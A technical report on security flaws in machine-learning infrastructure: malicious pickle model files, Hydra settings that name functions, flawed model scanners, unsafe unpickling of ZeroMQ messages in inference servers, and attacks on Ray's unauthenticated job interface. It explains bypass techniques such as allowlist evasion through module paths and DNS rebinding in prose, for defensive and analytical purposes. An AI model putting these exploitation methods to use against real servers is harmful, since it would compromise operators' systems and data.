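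The scores for the two flaws are hard to reconcile. Both attacks require someone to load a file, but the record for CVE-2025-32434 rates user interaction as "none". OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates it as "required" for CVE-2026-24747 and gives that flaw a score of 8.8. If the analyst had also treated the attack as local, the score would be 7.8, as in the earlier example of a malicious model file.

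Pradhan and colleagues report another bypass, in which the restricted mode stopped only 39 of 1,000 malicious files. Their attack replaces one of the allowlisted classes on the victim's machine, so the victim first has to install the attacker's Python package. An attacker who can get a package installed can usually run code already, so the result is fairly little evidence of a weakness in PyTorch itself.

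### What safetensors stores and what it leaves out

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 as a format that can't contain instructions. The file begins with a header in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, which gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor. The numbers themselves follow. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers should take up

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

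and the loader can reject the file if the positions in the header don't match. The header also has room for metadata, which consists of pairs of text strings.

A loader for a data-only format can still have memory errors like those in TensorFlow. vuln.today lists CVE-2026-27940 in llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The models come in GGUF, another data-only format. A calculation in the file reader could overflow, causing llama.cpp to reserve too little memory and then write more than 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved space. An earlier fix to the same component had not prevented this.

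A safetensors file also has no code for the model's layers and no instructions for preparing the input. A library has to supply the code, and it usually reads the model's settings from a separate file, `config.json`, in the same folder. The format protects the user only if the library handles those settings safely.

### Settings that name a function

In April 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported flaws that could let a model file run code when loaded by any of three libraries: Nvidia's NeMo, used for speech and language models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, used for forecasting; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product that detects such files, had found no attacks using these flaws by December 2025.

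All three libraries used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from settings. A settings file gives Hydra a `_target_`, normally the name of a class such as a type of layer, and the arguments to pass to it. Hydra also accepts the name of any function, which the libraries' developers seem to have overlooked. If the target is `print` and the argument is "Hello world", Hydra prints the message. Pickle's REDUCE instruction calls functions in much the same way.

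Uni2TS loads weights only from safetensors files, but an attacker could put a function's name in `config.json`. FlexTok could also read its settings from metadata in the safetensors header. In both cases, the safetensors format worked as designed, but the library treated stored text as the name of something to run.

NeMo's flaw had existed since at least 2020, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 700 models in NeMo's format. Nvidia assigned CVE-2025-23304 and fixed the flaw in version 2.3.2. The fix first checks that the target's name begins with an approved package such as `nemo`. Python lets a program reach one module through another, so `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` would pass this check but runs operating system commands. NeMo therefore also looks up the target and checks where it comes from.

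Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden functions, but it compares only exact names, so the same trick gets around it. Hydra's documentation says that users shouldn't rely on the list alone. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Not all of these are necessarily vulnerable, since a library is safe if it passes Hydra only settings that its own developers wrote.

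Keras, a model-building library closely tied to TensorFlow, had a similar flaw. Its `safe_mode` protection blocks Lambda layers, which can contain arbitrary Python code, but Digregorio and colleagues found that a model could run code without them. The JSON file inside a Keras model names a Python module and class for each layer, and if the name referred to a function instead of a class, Keras made no further checks. A file could therefore list Python's function for starting other programs as a layer, and Keras would call it while building the model.

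Google assigned CVE-2025-1550 to this flaw, and Keras 3.9 restricted imports to an allowlist of modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues then found a function inside Keras that turns off safe mode. A model file could call it and then load unsafe content, so Keras added more checks. PyTorch's restricted mode has held up better, perhaps because it rebuilds only tensors and simple values, while Keras rebuilds the whole model, which requires many more functions.

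### Malicious files on public hubs

By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models (quoted in Digregorio et al., 2025). These issues are scanner alarms, and most such alarms don't correspond to attacks.

In a 2026 paper, Digregorio and colleagues ran the files instead. They took 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025 and could load 77,974 without extra software. Their system records every request a file makes to the operating system during loading and compares it with a short list of requests that harmless models make. It flagged 23 files, about 1 in 3,400 of those loaded, and manual inspection showed that all were malicious. Some ran system commands, and others opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command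 line on the victim's machine.

Even some of these may be demonstrations. One malicious sample that Qin and colleagues analysed has a name that refers to BSidesSF, a security conference, and Pradhan and colleagues uploaded theirs under the name "dont_download_this". An earlier monitoring project, MalHug, found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, many of which researchers reused in a later test set. Digregorio and colleagues examined 80 supposedly malicious files from that set and judged 21 harmless, including 18 that only printed a message or did something similar. This relabelling improves the results of their own system, which ignores such files, but printing a message is hardly an attack.

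Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 popular model repositories, each created between July 2025 and June 2026 and downloaded over 1,000 times a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 files and had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 files marked unsafe and found them all harmless. They also found nothing malicious in 685 pickle files that had no scan result. Attackers seem to have had little success in getting malicious files into popular repositories, though the researchers did not inspect the files marked safe.

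Most of the 21 false alarms were YOLO models that use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Attackers also use `getattr`, and ordinary scanners classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports. Hugging Face's pickle scanner uses lists of allowed and forbidden names, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) argues that such lists can never be complete.

Qin and colleagues measured three open-source scanners on 706 harmless files:

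| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms among scanned files |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The "files it could scan" column also includes nine attack files. Seven of these packaged the pickle instructions in ways that PyTorch or another framework can open but none of the three scanners could read.

The scanners also miss attacks in files they can read. Pradhan and colleagues tested scanners on 3,000 malicious files, and PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of them. Fickling caught them all but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. These attacks are harder to carry out than those using an ordinary malicious pickle, because they work only if the victim installs or downloads something besides the model.

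Malicious files are so rare that a scanner with PickleScan's false alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms even if it caught every attack. On the 77,974 files that Digregorio and colleagues ran, it would flag about 19,800 harmless files along with the 23 malicious ones, and few users would keep taking its warnings seriously.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, reduces the false alarm rate to 0.7%. It follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and keeps only the steps that lead to a suspicious call, which in one malicious file cut 258 steps to two. It then asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like part of rebuilding a model. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in its benchmark, but a 0.7% false alarm rate would still mean over 500 false alarms on the same 77,974 files.

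A label can also make a malicious file look safe. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own exploits to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Two of the exploits attacked Skops, a format for simpler models that Hugging Face promotes as secure. None of the site's scanners supported Skops, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe". PickleScan classified another malicious file as "not a pickle" when its name ended in `.skops`, but recognised the same file when the name ended in `.pkl`.

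### Who is at fault and what gets a CVE ID

A malicious model file can't have its own CVE ID, since the CVE rules exclude general-purpose malware. Pickle's ability to run code is also a poor candidate because Python openly documents it. The clearest candidate is a loader that fails to provide a protection its developers promised. In CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch's restricted mode could run a stranger's code even though PyTorch had told users that they were safe. PyTorch's old default could also do this for years, but that was documented behaviour.

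Flaws in programs that call the loader can get CVE IDs too. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the code that resumes an interrupted training run called `torch.load` without asking for the restricted mode. That call is dangerous only with PyTorch versions before 2.6, where the default was unrestricted. vuln.today lists the flaw as CVE-2026-1839, with a score of 6.5. CVE-2025-33244, with a score of 9.0, is another unsafe-loading flaw that depends on PyTorch versions before 2.6, this time in Nvidia's APEX library. The CVE rules' exception for well-documented defaults may be why these IDs went to the calling programs.

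Google and the Keras team disagreed about whether to fix a flaw in Keras's `safe_mode` setting. When a user opened an older `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras silently ignored the setting. Google's security team declined to fix this and told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras team fixed it anyway in version 3.11.3, and Google, acting as CNA, assigned CVE-2025-9905.

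The Keras team's view seems more reasonable, given how users understand the word "safe". Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 worried about the file running arbitrary code with safe mode off, but only 8 did with it on. The sample is small, but the CVE definition covers implicit security policies, and a setting called `safe_mode` is close to an explicit one.

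Hubs and users are harder to fit into the CVE system. A hosted service can have CVE records, but when a scanner misses a malicious file, the usual fix is a new detection rule, as happened after CVE-2025-1550. Users bear some responsibility when they switch off a protection to load a stranger's file, but it is hard to blame them much if the supplier told them to do so or the hub marked the file "Safe".

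Whether a flaw gets a CVE ID also depends on the maintainers' choices. Unit 42 lists CVE IDs for NeMo and Uni2TS but none for FlexTok, which passed untrusted settings to Hydra in the same way. FlexTok's developers fixed the code in June 2025 and added a warning to the documentation. Salesforce fixed Uni2TS that July, and the flaw has an ID from the following year, CVE-2026-22584. A company that relies on CVE records to find outdated software could get an alert about an old copy of NeMo or Uni2TS, but probably not of FlexTok.

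## Inference servers: one unsafe pattern copied from project to project

Inference servers also use pickle for the messages their processes send each other. If a server unpickles whatever arrives, an attacker who can reach the right network port can run code on it with one message, without persuading anyone to open a model file. Since 2024, researchers have found this mistake in at least nine projects, some of which had copied code from one another. No attacks using it are publicly known.

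### Why one model needs several processes

A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, while many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB of memory. The server therefore splits each large table of weights across several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. A separate worker process usually controls each GPU, and for the largest models these workers run on several machines. A scheduler decides which requests to handle next and sends instructions to the workers.

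Some companies divide the work further, for example by having one group of machines read the prompts and another generate the replies. Others add a cache server. While reading a prompt, a language model calculates numbers for each token, called keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. A program such as LMCache can store these numbers (the KV cache) so that the model doesn't have to reprocess a long document each time another user asks about it.

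All these processes have to exchange data. A worker may hold a Python object, such as a list of requests or a tensor from the cache, but a network carries only bytes. According to LMCache's developers, when a worker and the cache server can't share memory directly, the worker gathers the cache blocks it needs, turns them into bytes with pickle, and sends them through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. The cache server turns the bytes back into tensors and writes them into its own memory. Pickle is convenient because nobody has to design a message format.

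### How one message takes over a server

To receive ZeroMQ messages, a program opens a socket, a connection point with a network address and a port number. ZeroMQ's Python package, pyzmq, has a function called `recv_pyobj` that waits for a message, unpickles its bytes with `pickle.loads`, and returns the resulting Python object.

Suppose a worker listens on port 5555 for lists of requests. An attacker connects and sends a pickle that runs a system command, just as a malicious model file would. The worker may stop with an error because it didn't get a list of requests, but the attacker's command has already run.

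ZeroMQ doesn't verify who sent a message unless the programmer adds a check. The programmer can also limit who can connect. A socket that listens on localhost accepts connections only from the same machine, so it can't be reached by workers on other machines. The easy alternative is the address `tcp://*`, which opens the socket on every network the machine belongs to, possibly including the public internet. Many developers seem to have assumed that only their own workers would connect.

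### ShadowMQ, from Llama Stack to Max Server

Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, describes how the security company Oligo came across the pattern. In 2024 its researchers noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, called `recv_pyobj` on a socket without authentication. They then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code in several of them. Lumelsky named the pattern ShadowMQ. By November 2025 the projects had responded as follows:

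| Project | CVE ID | Date of response | Severity score | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | 6.3 or 9.3 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | 8.0 | Left the flaw in an old engine that was off by default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | 8.8 or 9.3 | Added a check on the sender |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | none | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
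| SGLang | none | no date given | none | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | none | none | none | Left the flaw in place |

The severity scores depend on who assigned them. The Hacker News (2025) gives both 6.3 and 9.3 for the Llama Stack flaw, which makes it either medium or critical. It gives 8.8 for the TensorRT-LLM flaw, while Lumelsky cites a score of 9.3 from NVD.

The evidence of copying is clearest for SGLang, a popular server for language models, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". According to Lumelsky, Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, Lumelsky points to similar code but not to an "Adapted from" comment. Their developers may have made the mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is a ready-made function that performs the unsafe step itself. Oligo noticed the pattern first in Llama Stack, but the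 other projects did not necessarily copy it from there.

JSON and MessagePack (a more compact binary format) normally carry only data, so switching to them removes the cause of the problem. Nvidia's fix was an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and can reject a message with the wrong code before unpickling it. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but an attacker who steals it from one machine may still be able to run code on the others.

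Oligo recorded demonstrations of working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in production. The total is a fairly poor guide to how many servers an attacker could take over, because many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ and a socket is vulnerable only if the program behind it unpickles messages. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, but Lumelsky doesn't report any real ones.

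### Whether vLLM fixed its flaw

vLLM had already had two similar flaws in its link to Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) covers the first, CVE-2025-29783, from March 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes the second, which became public six weeks later and involved sockets listening on all network interfaces. vLLM patched that one in version 0.8.5, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-32444 Detail*.

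The flaw that Oligo reported, CVE-2025-30165, is harder to exploit. In V0, vLLM's older engine, the worker machines connect to a primary machine and unpickle whatever it sends them. An attacker can't just connect to a worker, so they have to control the primary machine or redirect the traffic, for example by corrupting the address tables that machines on a local network use to find each other. The flaw is therefore most useful to someone who has already broken into one machine and wants to take over the rest.

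Lumelsky lists this flaw as fixed because vLLM made a newer, safe engine, V1, the default. But in vLLM's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces, the developers say they "decided not to fix" it. They considered the necessary changes too invasive for the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and they expected few people to run it across several machines. They advised anyone who did so to keep the machines on a secure network.

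The same OSV entry nevertheless lists 0.10.0 as the first fixed version, probably because vLLM had removed the old code by then. A scanner that relies on this entry would flag every copy of 0.9.2, even though most would be running the safe engine.

vLLM's decision seems reasonable for vLLM, given how few users were affected. But its new default had no effect on SGLang, which had copied the same code.

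The severity scores again depend on small judgements. OSV lists this flaw at 8.0 and the first Mooncake flaw at 9.0. In both cases, the analyst assumed an attacker on a neighbouring network who already had some privileges. The inputs differ only in scope, because the Mooncake analyst decided that the damage would cross into a separately controlled part of the system.

A socket can stay exposed even when a developer tries to restrict it. OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* describes another vLLM component that unpickled data from the network, this time without ZeroMQ. vLLM passed a specific address to PyTorch's TCPStore, which handled the connection, but TCPStore listened on all interfaces. In reply to a private report, PyTorch's developers said this behaviour was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround.

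### The same mistake in 2026

SGLang's incomplete fixes left other sockets open. Orca Security found two, one in the part that generates images and other media and one in the part that lets a separate machine encode inputs. Both flaws, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, let an attacker run code without logging in if the operator has turned on the affected feature and the attacker can reach the port. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note about them on 12 March 2026. SGLang's maintainers hadn't responded or released a patch when Orca published its report, but they later fixed both flaws in version 0.5.10.

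In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described another SGLang socket, in a backup subsystem, that unpickled messages from anyone. The vulnerability has a score of 9.1. Lumelsky's report had named SGLang and explained the mistake in detail eight months earlier.

KTransformers, another program for running large models, had a scheduler that listened on all network interfaces and unpickled incoming messages. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* rates the flaw 9.3. The same kind of flaw in LMDeploy got a CVE ID in August, according to MITRE's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026).

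On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in LMCache, and scored it 9.8. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), no fixed version existed that day, and LMCache had not published an advisory. The flaw was in every stable release from 0.3.9 (October 2025) to 0.5.5.

The vulnerability affects LMCache's multiprocess mode, which runs the cache as a separate server. This server listens only on localhost by default, but sharing the cache between machines requires changing that setting. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters, opened the socket on every interface. JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to a server that other machines can reach. An attacker who got in would have full control of the container, because LMCache's official container images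 ran the process as root, the account with the highest privileges.

LMCache already used MessagePack, the format that Modular had adopted as its fix. MessagePack lets programmers define their own data types, and LMCache had defined one that held pickled data. vuln.today's *Lmcache* explains that the server unpickled this data before the request-handling code ran. A reviewer who saw only the use of MessagePack could easily have concluded that LMCache was safe.

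The fix arrived within nine days, and by 16 October OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as fixed. The new version no longer uses pickle for these messages and accepts only approved data types. Its containers don't run as root, and its example deployments listen on localhost. It also changes the message format, so a company may have to update its cache servers and workers together. vuln.today has found no public exploit code and gives an EPSS estimate of 0.7%, but The Hacker News notes that JFrog's advisory includes no way for operators to tell whether someone has already attacked their server.

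Removing pickle doesn't protect a service that lets anyone use it without a login. vuln.today lists four more LMCache flaws from 7 October, all involving web services open to anyone who can reach them. One flaw, scored 9.3, lets a visitor run any Python script on the service. Another reveals passwords and keys stored in the server's settings. vuln.today marks a patch as available for the pickle flaw but not for these four.

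### A flaw that arrives through the video decoder

Bugs in the packages a server installs can also make it vulnerable. Many models now accept images and video, and vLLM uses other projects' libraries to decode them. CVE-2026-22778, which became public in February 2026, combines an error in how vLLM handles invalid images with a memory error in one of those libraries.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the attacker first sends an invalid image. The image library PIL produces an error, and vLLM returns the error text to the sender, including an address from the server's heap. Operating systems place a program's data at random positions so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where that data is. The leaked address reduces the possibilities the attacker would have to try from about 4 billion to about 8.

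The attacker then exploits a heap overflow in the JPEG2000 decoder that comes with OpenCV and FFmpeg, two widely used media libraries. JPEG2000 is an image format that can also appear inside video files. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* says that sending vLLM a link to a malicious video is enough to run commands on the server. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1. The "millions" in the title seems to come from vLLM's 3 million downloads a month, but automated systems often download a package many times, and a server that runs a text-only model has no reason to decode video.

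No attacks using this flaw are publicly known either. *vLLM 0.8.3*, a page from the scanning company Pentest-Tools, lists it as absent from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

Another FFmpeg flaw followed in June. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes CVE-2026-8461, a memory error in a decoder for an uncommon video format, and names vLLM among the many projects that inherited it. JFrog used a 50 KB video file to take over two other programs, the media server Jellyfin and the file-sharing system Nextcloud, but doesn't claim to have done the same to vLLM.

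### One cause and many CVE IDs

FFmpeg's decoder error has one CVE ID, however many products contain FFmpeg, while the unsafe unpickling of messages from a ZeroMQ socket has at least 12 CVE IDs across eight projects. Sarathi-Serve has the same flaw but no ID for it. In principle, when FFmpeg gets a new CVE record, a company can find the servers to update by searching for FFmpeg in its dependency lists, which record the packages in each product.

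Such lists are often incomplete, though this can be fixed. For example, OpenCV's ready-made Python package includes a compiled copy of FFmpeg, so a list that covers only Python packages would include OpenCV but not FFmpeg.

A better list of dependencies doesn't help with copied code. When SGLang's developers adapted a file from vLLM, the file became part of SGLang's own code without making vLLM a dependency. The record for CVE-2025-30165 names only the package `vllm`, so a company that ran SGLang and checked the record against its list would have found no match.

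pyzmq does appear on dependency lists, but it isn't a useful warning sign. `recv_pyobj` does what its developers intended, so pyzmq has no flaw to record. Many harmless programs also depend on it, including the Jupyter notebooks that data scientists use every day. An alert for every product that contains pyzmq would be almost entirely false alarms.

CWE-502, the identifier for unsafe deserialization, fits all of these flaws, and the reports on SGLang use it. But it covers every language and type of product, from model files to Java web servers, so searching for it won't isolate flaws in inference servers' ZeroMQ sockets. Analysts also apply it inconsistently. OffSeq's entry for the LMCache flaw lists only CWE-306, missing authentication, which is fair because the socket had no login, but a search of that data for CWE-502 would miss the flaw.

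More importantly, a CWE number describes a flaw that someone has already found. SGLang's users can't learn from it that the file in their server came from vLLM. An advisory could include that information if its writer knew about the copy, and OSV's format has a field for related entries. GitLab's entry for the second Mooncake flaw refers to the first, but both flaws were in the same part of the same project, where the connection was easy to notice.

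The remaining option is to search the source code, as Oligo did. A simple search for `recv_pyobj` would find Llama Stack's flaw but miss the one in vLLM, which receives the bytes and unpickles them on separate lines. It would also miss the one in LMCache, which unpickles the data in a different file from the socket code. To catch all three, a tool has to follow the data from the network to `pickle.loads`, much as PHOENIX follows a tensor from Python into C++.

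Developers who fix a flaw of this kind could at least search public code for distinctive lines from the faulty file and warn the projects that contain them. This would find direct copies such as SGLang's, but not cases where a team made the same mistake independently, as LMCache's may have. LMCache released its faulty code a month before Lumelsky's report appeared, and then almost 11 months passed before anyone published a CVE record for it.

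## Ray: an exploited flaw that its maintainers call a design choice

Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, is designed to run code that users send it, whereas SGLang and LMCache allowed this by mistake. For years, Ray's default settings let anyone who could reach it over the network run code without logging in. Attackers have used this to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords since at least February 2024. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, fixed several related flaws but maintained that the missing login was not a vulnerability.

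### How Ray runs a job

Training a model or preparing its data often takes more computing power than one machine has. Ray splits the work into tasks and sends them to a cluster, a group of machines with one head node that coordinates them. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025), teams can move from one machine to thousands without managing the distribution themselves. The PyTorch Foundation has hosted the project since October 2025.

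Data scientists can send a training script from a laptop to a Ray cluster through the Jobs API, which is part of Ray's dashboard, a web service on the head node. The user sends a request containing a command, Ray runs the command on the cluster, and the user fetches the output. Ray doesn't restrict the command, because a training job may need to install packages, open files or start other programs.

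Without logging in, the security company Bishop Fox (2023) submitted a job that printed the machine's list of user accounts, and Ray returned the list. The company could do the same through Ray Client, a second interface on another port. Operators could require certificates to control who connected, but they could not give one user fewer rights than another.

Bishop Fox reported the missing login to Anyscale on 28 August 2023 and rated it critical. Around the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell sent two similar reports to the bug bounty site huntr, which closed them because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional. MITRE assigned CVE-2023-48022 to Bishop Fox's finding, and the record appeared that November.

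### A security boundary outside the cluster

Two days later, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) reported fixes for four of the five flaws that researchers had just published. It reported no fix for the fifth, the missing login, which Anyscale did not consider a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale places the security boundary around the cluster, so operators must keep untrusted machines out with firewalls and private networks, and Ray can then trust whoever is inside.

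One of the four fixed flaws let an attacker run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address. Anyscale accepted this was a bug but argued that the attacker gained nothing from it, since anyone who could send that request could also ask Ray to run the same code directly. TensorFlow's developers make a similar argument about memory errors involving untrusted models.

The argument works for the malformed address. But for the missing login, it rests on the disputed claim that everyone who can reach the dashboard has permission to run code. That claim is true only if the operator has set up the network as Anyscale expects.

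Anyscale's second reason for leaving out a login was that users might rely on it too much and neglect the security of the network around the cluster. But it conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer of defence.

Many users did not keep their clusters private. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes deployment templates on GitHub that opened the dashboard on every network interface, and an official Kubernetes guide that encouraged users to expose it. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the dashboard had a Jobs API. Anyscale strengthened the warnings in its documentation after Bishop Fox published its findings, so people who set up clusters earlier may have seen weaker warnings.

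### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were submitting their own jobs to exposed Ray dashboards, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They installed cryptocurrency miners on the GPUs and opened reverse shells so they could return. To find victims, they submitted test jobs that made a server look up an internet address they were watching, and they knew from each lookup that another server would run their code.

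The compromised machines held database passwords, private login keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo doesn't show that the attackers took all of these. Its clearest evidence is for password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), which the job history shows the attackers reading several times. An attacker could have done the most damage to other people with the Hugging Face tokens, by replacing a company's published models with malicious files.

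Oligo writes of thousands of compromised servers and also of hundreds of compromised clusters. Both figures could be right, since a cluster usually contains many machines. Its estimate that the hardware was worth almost a billion dollars needs more care. Oligo cites a top rental price of $858,480 a year for a GPU machine on Amazon's cloud, and at that price

$1,000,000,000 / $858,480 ≈ 1,165 machines

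rented for a year would cost a billion dollars. The estimate therefore reflects what the hardware would cost to rent, and the attackers' income was probably far smaller. One of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

The campaign's start date is also uncertain. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, follows Oligo in dating the campaign from September 2023, but the earliest miner Oligo found was installed on 21 February 2024. The September date comes from an IP address that had been accepting connections on the relevant port since then, which doesn't prove that anyone had broken in.

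### The second campaign

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a further campaign, by new attackers, that Oligo noticed in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers again found victims by submitting test jobs that contacted an outside address. When a later job failed, they read the error message in Ray's logs, corrected their code and tried again.

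Once inside, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster. The scheduler is designed to distribute code, so they did not need to break into each machine separately. Compromised clusters then sent test jobs to other exposed dashboards to find more victims.

The miners used about 60% of a cluster's processors, presumably to avoid drawing attention, and ran under the names of ordinary system processes. On clusters with Nvidia A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use even while a miner was running. The attackers also shut down rival groups' miners and blocked those groups' mining pools.

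Besides mining, the attackers took a password that gave full control of a company's production database, and they kept one reverse shell open for 22 hours. Some machines had a tool for overloading other people's servers. Another exposed machine gave access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, though Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report that anyone copied it. The largest compromised cluster had thousands of machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

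Infected machines fetched updated code every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a site for hosting code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after a report from Oligo. The attackers moved to GitHub five days later, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language model wrote much of the attack code because its structure and explanatory comments resemble a model's output, which seems plausible, though the resemblance doesn't prove it.

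### How many servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It includes honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the remaining servers as vulnerable or compromised. The growth figure is also doubtful, because one of the charts describes a tenfold increase, while going from a few thousand to 230,000 would be perhaps fiftyfold or more.

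Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray* reports about 2,100 vulnerable instances, less than a hundredth of Oligo's count, without explaining the method. The figure is for a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which mainly affects Ray on developers' own computers. An internet scan can't detect most of those, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Neither is a reliable count of the clusters that attackers have taken over. The best evidence for that is still the hundreds that Oligo found in 2024.

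### A web page that submits a job

CVE-2025-62593 lets an attacker reach a copy of Ray that its user never exposed. A developer who tests a program on a laptop usually runs Ray there too, and Ray listens only on localhost. Other machines can't connect to it, but the developer's web browser can, and the browser runs code from every page the developer visits.

Ray tried to block such requests by checking the User-Agent, a label that a program sends to identify itself. Browsers' labels begin with "Mozilla", so Ray refused job requests whose labels began that way. But according to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), Firefox and Safari let the code on a page change the label, as the web standard allows. A bug in Chrome prevented this, so Chrome was safe from the attack.

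The attacker also has to get around the same-origin policy, a browser rule that limits what a page from one site can do with another, and can do so through DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first points to their own server, which delivers the page, and shortly afterwards points to the developer's machine. The browser identifies sites by name, so it treats Ray as part of the attacker's site and lets the page submit a job. A malicious advertisement could be enough to start the attack. The same method can reach Ray on other machines in a company's private network, because the employee's browser sends the request from inside the firewall.

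Ray's developers acknowledged this flaw and fixed it in version 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025 by properly checking which site a browser request comes from. The advisory gave the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Two days later, CISA noted demonstration code but no attacks in the record published by MITRE (2025). On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog and gave federal agencies a short deadline. Saglam (2026) confirmed on Anyscale's behalf, in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, that the listing was accurate.

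It is unclear what those attacks looked like. Godinho reports in *RondoDox Botnet* that a network of hijacked devices tried to exploit the flaw on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE record appeared, which was possible because demonstration code was already public. The attempt could not have worked, since the request's User-Agent header began with "Mozilla" and Ray rejects such requests.

The attackers had also sent the request directly to a server on the internet, without involving anyone's browser. With a different label, it would have succeeded on an exposed cluster because Ray required no login, which is the flaw in CVE-2023-48022. The two flaws can therefore be confused in attack data. The difference matters to operators because upgrading to 2.52.0 stops the browser attack but does not, by itself, protect a dashboard that is open to the internet.

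### A CVE ID withdrawn within a week

Version 2.52.0 also introduced the authentication that Anyscale had promised almost two years earlier, but it was off by default. On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck, which is a CNA, published CVE-2025-34351 for this default. It rated the flaw 9.3 and credited Jonathan Leitschuh, who had also built the full browser attack.

VulnCheck withdrew the ID on 2 December. According to NVD, it did so at the request of MITRE's Top-Level Root, which supervises other CNAs. The stated reason was that the ID did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A later edit added a second reason, a conflict with CVE-2023-48022.

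The two reasons are hard to reconcile. If Ray's security model means that a missing login is not a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022 shouldn't exist either, yet the second reason relies on that CVE already covering the problem. If it does, the new ID was a duplicate and the programme didn't need to rule on the security model. The second reason is stronger, but it isn't conclusive, because a product with no login differs somewhat from one whose login is switched off.

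The three histories compare as follows:

| CVE ID | Flaw | Assigned by | Outcome | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | No login for submitting jobs | MITRE | Published but disputed | None |
| CVE-2025-34351 | New login off by default | VulnCheck | Rejected | None |
| CVE-2025-62593 | Web page can submit jobs to a local Ray | GitHub | Accepted, in KEV catalog | 2.52.0 |

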